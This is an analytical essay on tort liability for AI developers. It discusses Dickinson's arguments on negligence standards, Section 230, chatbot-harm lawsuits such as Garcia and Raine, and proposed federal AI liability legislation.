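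The most recent idea on his list is from Mihailis Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* (2025), which would call an AI system's conduct reasonable if the system causes less harm at a task than the weighted average for everyone who does that task, human or machine. If all drivers together injure four people per million trips, a system that injures three would count as reasonable, even on the trip when it hits someone. This test avoids any inquiry into how the system works, but victims of a better-than-average system would recover nothing.

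Dickinson doesn't choose among these options and thinks several might have a role. His examples are mostly vehicles, though he briefly mentions medical equipment and virtual assistants. Applying the options to a chatbot that talks someone into hurting himself requires inference from those examples, and some of the options don't fit that case well.

Res ipsa loquitur would rarely help a libel victim, because even careful developers' chatbots make things up. It might be more useful to the parents of a child whom a chatbot had coached toward suicide, if they could persuade a court that this doesn't ordinarily happen without carelessness. Under Diamantis's standard, the result depends on whether a court compares the chatbot with a trained counselor, a friend or a search engine. Insurance covers physical injuries such as a broken leg regardless of their cause, but few people are insured against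 the harm from false accusations of crime.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Dickinson assumes that a chatbot is a product when he writes that a libel may result from a "defective product design." This assumption matters little in a defamation case, because negligence is enough for a private plaintiff. It matters more to the families of people who died after talking to chatbots, since strict products liability applies only to products. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service and that the law on chatbots is unclear.

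*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the best-known ruling for the families. The Florida case concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, accepting at the pleading stage that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), she also let claims proceed against an upstream technology provider. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested her reasoning.

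Conway's distinction is easier to apply to a missing age check than to a sentence that encourages suicide, because the sentence both expresses an idea and results from the design. Dickinson's theory would let a plaintiff challenge the design that led to the sentence, but he doesn't discuss how far courts would allow this when the complaint is really about the words.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that a safer design was unavailable, though it can still argue that cutting off a suicidal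 teenager might do harm.

The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California sometimes lets plaintiffs prove a defect this way without offering an alternative design, so their claim could be easier to prove than Dickinson's account of design defects suggests.

In its answer, OpenAI focuses on causation. It says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Carmakers can seldom make this kind of argument, because cars injure people directly, whereas a chatbot's words do harm only through what someone then decides to do.

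When someone other than the user is harmed, there is the further question of whether the developer could have foreseen it. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and OpenAI faces separate suits over the two deaths. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit over his suicide while a state court heard the one over her death, but the order didn't decide who was at fault (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Foreseeability is an old question in negligence law, and it will be unusually factual here because the company has records of what its users typed.

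Raine's case is now grouped with others before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. The group began with 12 suits in February 2026 and had grown to 33 by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI maintains in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, which is still disputed. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported in July that the litigation could last for years.

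## Should lawmakers write new liability rules for AI?

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims based on an online company's use of generative AI, but it did not become law. Dickinson dates the bill to 2024 in his history of Section 230, though his footnotes give the correct year. He groups it with proposals that use the immunity as leverage over technology companies, and advises legislatures to reject them.

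Dickinson says the senators wanted to stop people from using tools like ChatGPT to make deepfakes that deceive consumers or voters, and tried to do so by threatening to take away a valuable defense. He groups their proposal with the Biased Algorithm Deterrence Act, which would have denied services immunity for claims over users' posts that they had shown out of chronological order. Dickinson argues that if the immunity is good policy, all internet companies should have it, and if it is bad policy, Congress should eliminate it. Selective exceptions give legislators bargaining power but are unlikely to produce a coherent law.

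This objection is stronger against some bills than others. Dickinson criticizes a proposal to remove immunity for carrying content written by the Chinese Communist Party, because the law has not traditionally policed such content by making companies liable for other people's conduct. But offline companies have always had to answer for false statements they produce themselves. A bill confirming that AI developers must do the same would bring online and offline law closer together. Dickinson counts the same effect in favor of the 2018 sex-trafficking exception, though he doesn't think such small amendments are a long-term solution.

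The breadth of the 2023 bill is easier to criticize. If the bill reached every claim involving a company's "use" of generative AI, a forum that screened posts with a language model might lose its protection for what its users wrote. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a court declined to strip immunity from a platform for that kind of moderation.

### Waiting for the Supreme Court

Dickinson thinks Section 230 will eventually need broad reform, because hybrid wrongs come in too many varieties for Congress to fix one at a time. He doubts that Congress will pass it. Democrats mostly complain that platforms leave harmful material up, while Republicans complain that they take conservative speech down. Members of Congress also often lack the expertise to regulate complex technology. Congress defunded its advisory Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Dickinson suggests that it might be time to reconsider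 that decision.

He therefore expects reform to come through the Supreme Court. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should, in an appropriate case, consider whether the text of Section 230 supports the immunity platforms enjoy. The Court had never interpreted the statute when Dickinson wrote his history, so it could endorse the existing case law, adjust it or start again. He thinks that a close reading of the text supports sweeping change but that the justices may hesitate because they know their limits. Justice Elena Kagan said during one argument that they were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet."

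State courts could act first. As Dickinson pointed out in his 2022 essay, they must follow the Supreme Court on federal law but need not follow the federal appeals courts, which decided most of the leading cases.

Dickinson reassures supporters of the current law that even a complete repeal of Section 230 wouldn't lead to a surge in liability. Section 230 is only a defense, so without it a plaintiff would still need a plausible legal claim and would have to overcome common-law limits, such as those on conduit liability. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that platforms had aided terrorists without deciding whether Section 230 applied.

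These protections would help AI developers less than they help websites. Conduit liability would not protect a developer whose chatbot invented a criminal conviction. It would protect one whose chatbot accurately repeated a newspaper's mistake, but perhaps only until the victim complained, which would bring back the heckler's veto that worried the *Zeran* court. The protection in *Taamneh* was also expensive to obtain, since Twitter had to go to the Supreme Court to win.

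### The case against new statutes

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues more broadly that legislators should rarely write laws for particular technologies. He thinks people tend to marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. He finds this pattern in the Church's restrictions on printing and the 1950s panic over comic books, and his most detailed example is the elevator.

Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York in 1854 by having an assistant cut the rope while he stood on the platform. Three years later a department store installed a passenger elevator, then removed it because customers wouldn't ride it. When people were hurt, courts mostly applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care, while legislatures wrote more specific laws. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute. New York prohibited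 women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Other statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, so the laws that look silly now aren't a fair sample. Dickinson mentions elevators' decades-long safety record but doesn't ask how much these requirements contributed to it. The courts' record was also mixed. In an 1895 Wisconsin case that he cites in a footnote, an injured person lost a suit against an elevator manufacturer because the two had no contract. Judges eventually dropped that requirement, but the common law's ability to adapt didn't help people who were hurt before then.

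His next argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who observed that the knowledge needed to plan a society is scattered among millions of people. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand sensors and software, which is difficult but possible. They would also have to know how much risk each person will accept for convenience, and nobody can collect that information. A ban on deceptive deepfake advertisements might prevent some fraud but also discourage political parody, and Dickinson says no one knows which effect is larger.

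This argument seems right about laws that tell developers how to build their systems. It is less persuasive against laws that make developers pay for harm, because those leave the design to the people who know most about it. Judges face some of the same uncertainty when they decide whether a safer chatbot was feasible, but they have evidence about an actual injury, and a trial judge's mistake affects fewer people than a mistake by Congress.

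Dickinson also worries about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies care intensely about a new law and can supply the expertise that legislators lack, while each voter has little at stake. His main example is California's 2018 privacy act. Legislators rushed to pass it to head off a stricter ballot initiative, relying partly on language from lobbyists. Large companies could absorb its costs more easily than small ones, though he concedes that the act meaningfully expanded users' rights. He also cites OpenAI's 2025 letter urging the US government to ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor.

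In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and that it puts the company's business interests ahead of its stated safety concerns. The episode gives Dickinson some support because it shows a developer trying to shape its own regulation. But it doesn't show that the attempt worked, and AI safety advocates widely criticized the draft once it leaked.

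Companies can also lobby against new laws. In his history of Section 230, Dickinson names "beneficiaries of the status quo" among the groups likely to influence Congress. If those beneficiaries can block reform, leaving the law unchanged does not protect against industry capture.

Dickinson also worries about selective enforcement. Agencies can't pursue every violation, and officials may go after political enemies or cases that make headlines. He uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 to show how a vague law makes this easier. Congress wrote it to catch hackers, then extended it in 1996 to almost any computer connected to the internet. Checking personal email at work could arguably violate it until the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Private liability rules take the choice of defendant away from officials, but private parties can abuse them too.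 Companies used the same act against each other and their employees in ordinary business disputes.

Dickinson argues that technology laws ossify, meaning that they become hard to update. Agencies must follow so many procedures to make a rule that they avoid revising old ones. He thinks precise rules age worst, while standards like "reasonable care" last longer because courts can apply them to situations nobody foresaw. On that reasoning, a short statute requiring AI developers to take reasonable care should escape much of his criticism. Yet Colorado's 2024 AI law requires reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and he includes it among the statutes he doubts lawmakers knew enough to write.

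Dickinson cites Section 230 itself as a technology-specific law that went wrong, because it gives online companies a defense that their offline competitors lack. The example is awkward for him because he wants to rely on judges, yet he blames the courts for expanding the immunity in three steps that the text did not require, and he says their case law has "become ossified." He could reply that Congress had limited them to the categories of publisher and speaker, which common-law judges could have revised. Even so, judges guessed early about a new technology and were slow to correct themselves.

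The article ends with four principles. Lawmakers should rely on general law by default and accept how little they can foresee, courts should have time to adapt existing doctrine, and innovation should proceed until it demonstrably causes harm. Dickinson would still hold innovators accountable for injuries, but the last principle works only when society can withstand the first injuries and learn from them. It can do so with elevators and misleading checkout pages, but less clearly with an AI system that could cause more damage than its developer could pay for.

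### Laws that expire

Dickinson and Kevin Frazier, an AI fellow at the University of Texas law school, expect politicians to legislate regardless of what scholars advise. As a fallback, their paper *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) proposes ways to make the resulting laws less permanent. They worry about bills like California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, which assigned the heaviest duties to developers according to the computing power used to train their models. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold meant for a few exceptional models will cover ordinary ones.

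A sunset clause would make a law expire unless legislators renewed it on evidence that it worked. If Congress had given Section 230 a ten-year sunset, it would have had to reconsider the statute in 2006, two years after Facebook launched. But renewal gives lobbyists another chance to influence the text. Legislators also need to specify what happens to people injured before a liability law expires.

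A sunrise clause would delay a law until the government could enforce it. A duty to submit safety documents, for example, might begin only once an agency had staff who could evaluate them. Opponents could keep such a law from taking effect by refusing to fund the agency.

Dickinson and Frazier would also require legislators to review each law's effects, and to decide in advance who will do the review, what they will measure and which findings would trigger repeal. They don't expect much of this to happen, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision, so they return to the common law as the better default.

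One objection to relying on courts is that AI is different. Dickinson and Frazier reply that courts have long handled complex systems, including industrial machinery, drugs and aircraft, and have adjusted the burden of proof where fault was hard to show. The drug and aircraft examples weaken this reply, because courts in those fields work alongside detailed public regulation, and regulators approve new drugs and certify aircraft before the public uses them. Dickinson and Frazier do accept targeted and temporary statutes for truly novel, systemic risks.

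They respond to the complaint that courts are slow by saying that slowness can be better than locking a mistake into law. This is little comfort to families already suing over a death, but a hurried statute might not help them either if it covered only future injuries.

They accept that a federal law may be justified for national coordination if it is narrow, temporary and based on evidence. They fear a patchwork of 50 state statutes, but the common law is also state law, so judges in Georgia and Delaware can disagree about chatbot libel just as their legislatures can.

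### Does Dickinson trust analogies?

Dickinson (2024) argued in *Beyond Social Media Analogues* that courts needed a new approach, two years before he defended old doctrine in *Law Proofing the Future*. He examined Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies could moderate users' speech. The companies said the laws violated their own First Amendment rights.

Two Supreme Court precedents supported opposite results. One let the organizers of a Boston parade exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group, because forcing them to include it would have changed their message. The other allowed California to make a shopping mall admit students handing out pamphlets. One federal appeals court compared platforms to the parade and ruled against Florida, and another compared them to the mall and ruled for Texas. Dickinson thought platforms were unlike either. A feed resembles an edited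 publication, while a user's own page is closer to a public square. Choosing one comparison also wouldn't explain why the law treats parades and malls differently.

He reluctantly suggested that courts develop new doctrine, perhaps from the old rules for common carriers such as railroads and telephone companies, which must serve everyone. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. It relied on its precedents about newspapers and parades instead of taking up his suggestion.

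Dickinson prefers judges to legislators in both articles, which explains part of the difference between them. It doesn't explain why social media "defies analogy" while AI fits easily into the law of misprints and elevators. A better explanation is that he thinks defamation law already has a clear underlying principle, which compelled-speech law lacks. If a publisher is liable because it was at fault, a judge can apply that principle to a chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot resembles a telephone directory.

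But some AI questions look more like the problem he described in 2024. Courts disagree about the comparison that determines whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and a system that searches, summarizes, converses and gives advice may need a different answer for each function. New judicial doctrine can also cause harm. Dickinson warned that common-carrier treatment could reduce innovation and protect the largest companies, the same harms he later attributed to statutes.

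### Exclude AI or protect it?

People who want Congress to exclude AI from Section 230 can use much of Dickinson's reasoning. An exclusion would remove a special defense and let courts decide cases under ordinary tort law, as he recommends, without creating a new duty or agency. It would also spare victims years of argument about who "provided" a chatbot's words and prevent an early ruling for developers from becoming entrenched precedent, as *Zeran* did.

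Laws that exclude generative AI from Section 230 are hard to draft. Many services now use generative AI to translate, moderate and summarize, so a broad exclusion would expose companies to suits over material their users wrote. A narrower law could deny immunity only for what the defendant's system adds, and keep it for a faithful quotation or summary of someone else's words. It would still single out a technology, but it would follow the distinction Section 230 already makes for everyone between a defendant's own content and someone else's. Dickinson's argument against selective exceptions is much weaker against such a law.

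Supporters of immunity can point out that in 1996 Congress protected an industry whose value nobody could predict, and Dickinson agrees that the immunity let countless websites and apps flourish. They can argue that without similar protection, a few large verdicts might drive out small AI developers and leave the market to companies with big legal departments. They can also argue that juries would see the person a chatbot harmed but not the many others who got useful answers from the same design. Dickinson makes a similar point about the Food and Drug Administration, which is blamed for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a good one.

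These are good reasons to keep weak suits cheap to defend, but they don't justify complete immunity for false statements that a developer's own system invents. Volokh objects that such immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue. If Congress wants to protect small developers, it could cap damages or require a complaint and a chance to correct the error before a suit. Dickinson might object to those rules too, but they would do less damage to the general law than a new immunity.

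### What Congress is considering

The main proposals in Congress now go well beyond the 2023 bill. In June 2026, Trahan and Obernolte released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Dickinson and Frazier recommend a similar time limit. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that by September, Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

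Such an override would be compatible with Dickinson's approach if it blocked only statutes written for AI, because state judges could still apply negligence and defamation law. If it also blocked ordinary tort claims against developers, it would displace the system he wants to rely on.

Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that in October Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

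Such a law might help in some of the cases Dickinson finds hardest, where a complex system injures a bystander and nobody can identify the mistake. He would leave those cases to the courts. Congress could settle the question sooner and for the whole country by passing a statute, but it might choose a bad rule.

Lawmakers would also have to account for Section 230 when creating any new right to sue. In *Force v. Facebook*, the court held that Section 230 barred a claim under a federal antiterrorism statute. Developers could try the same defense against a new federal AI law unless Congress expressly ruled it out, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018.
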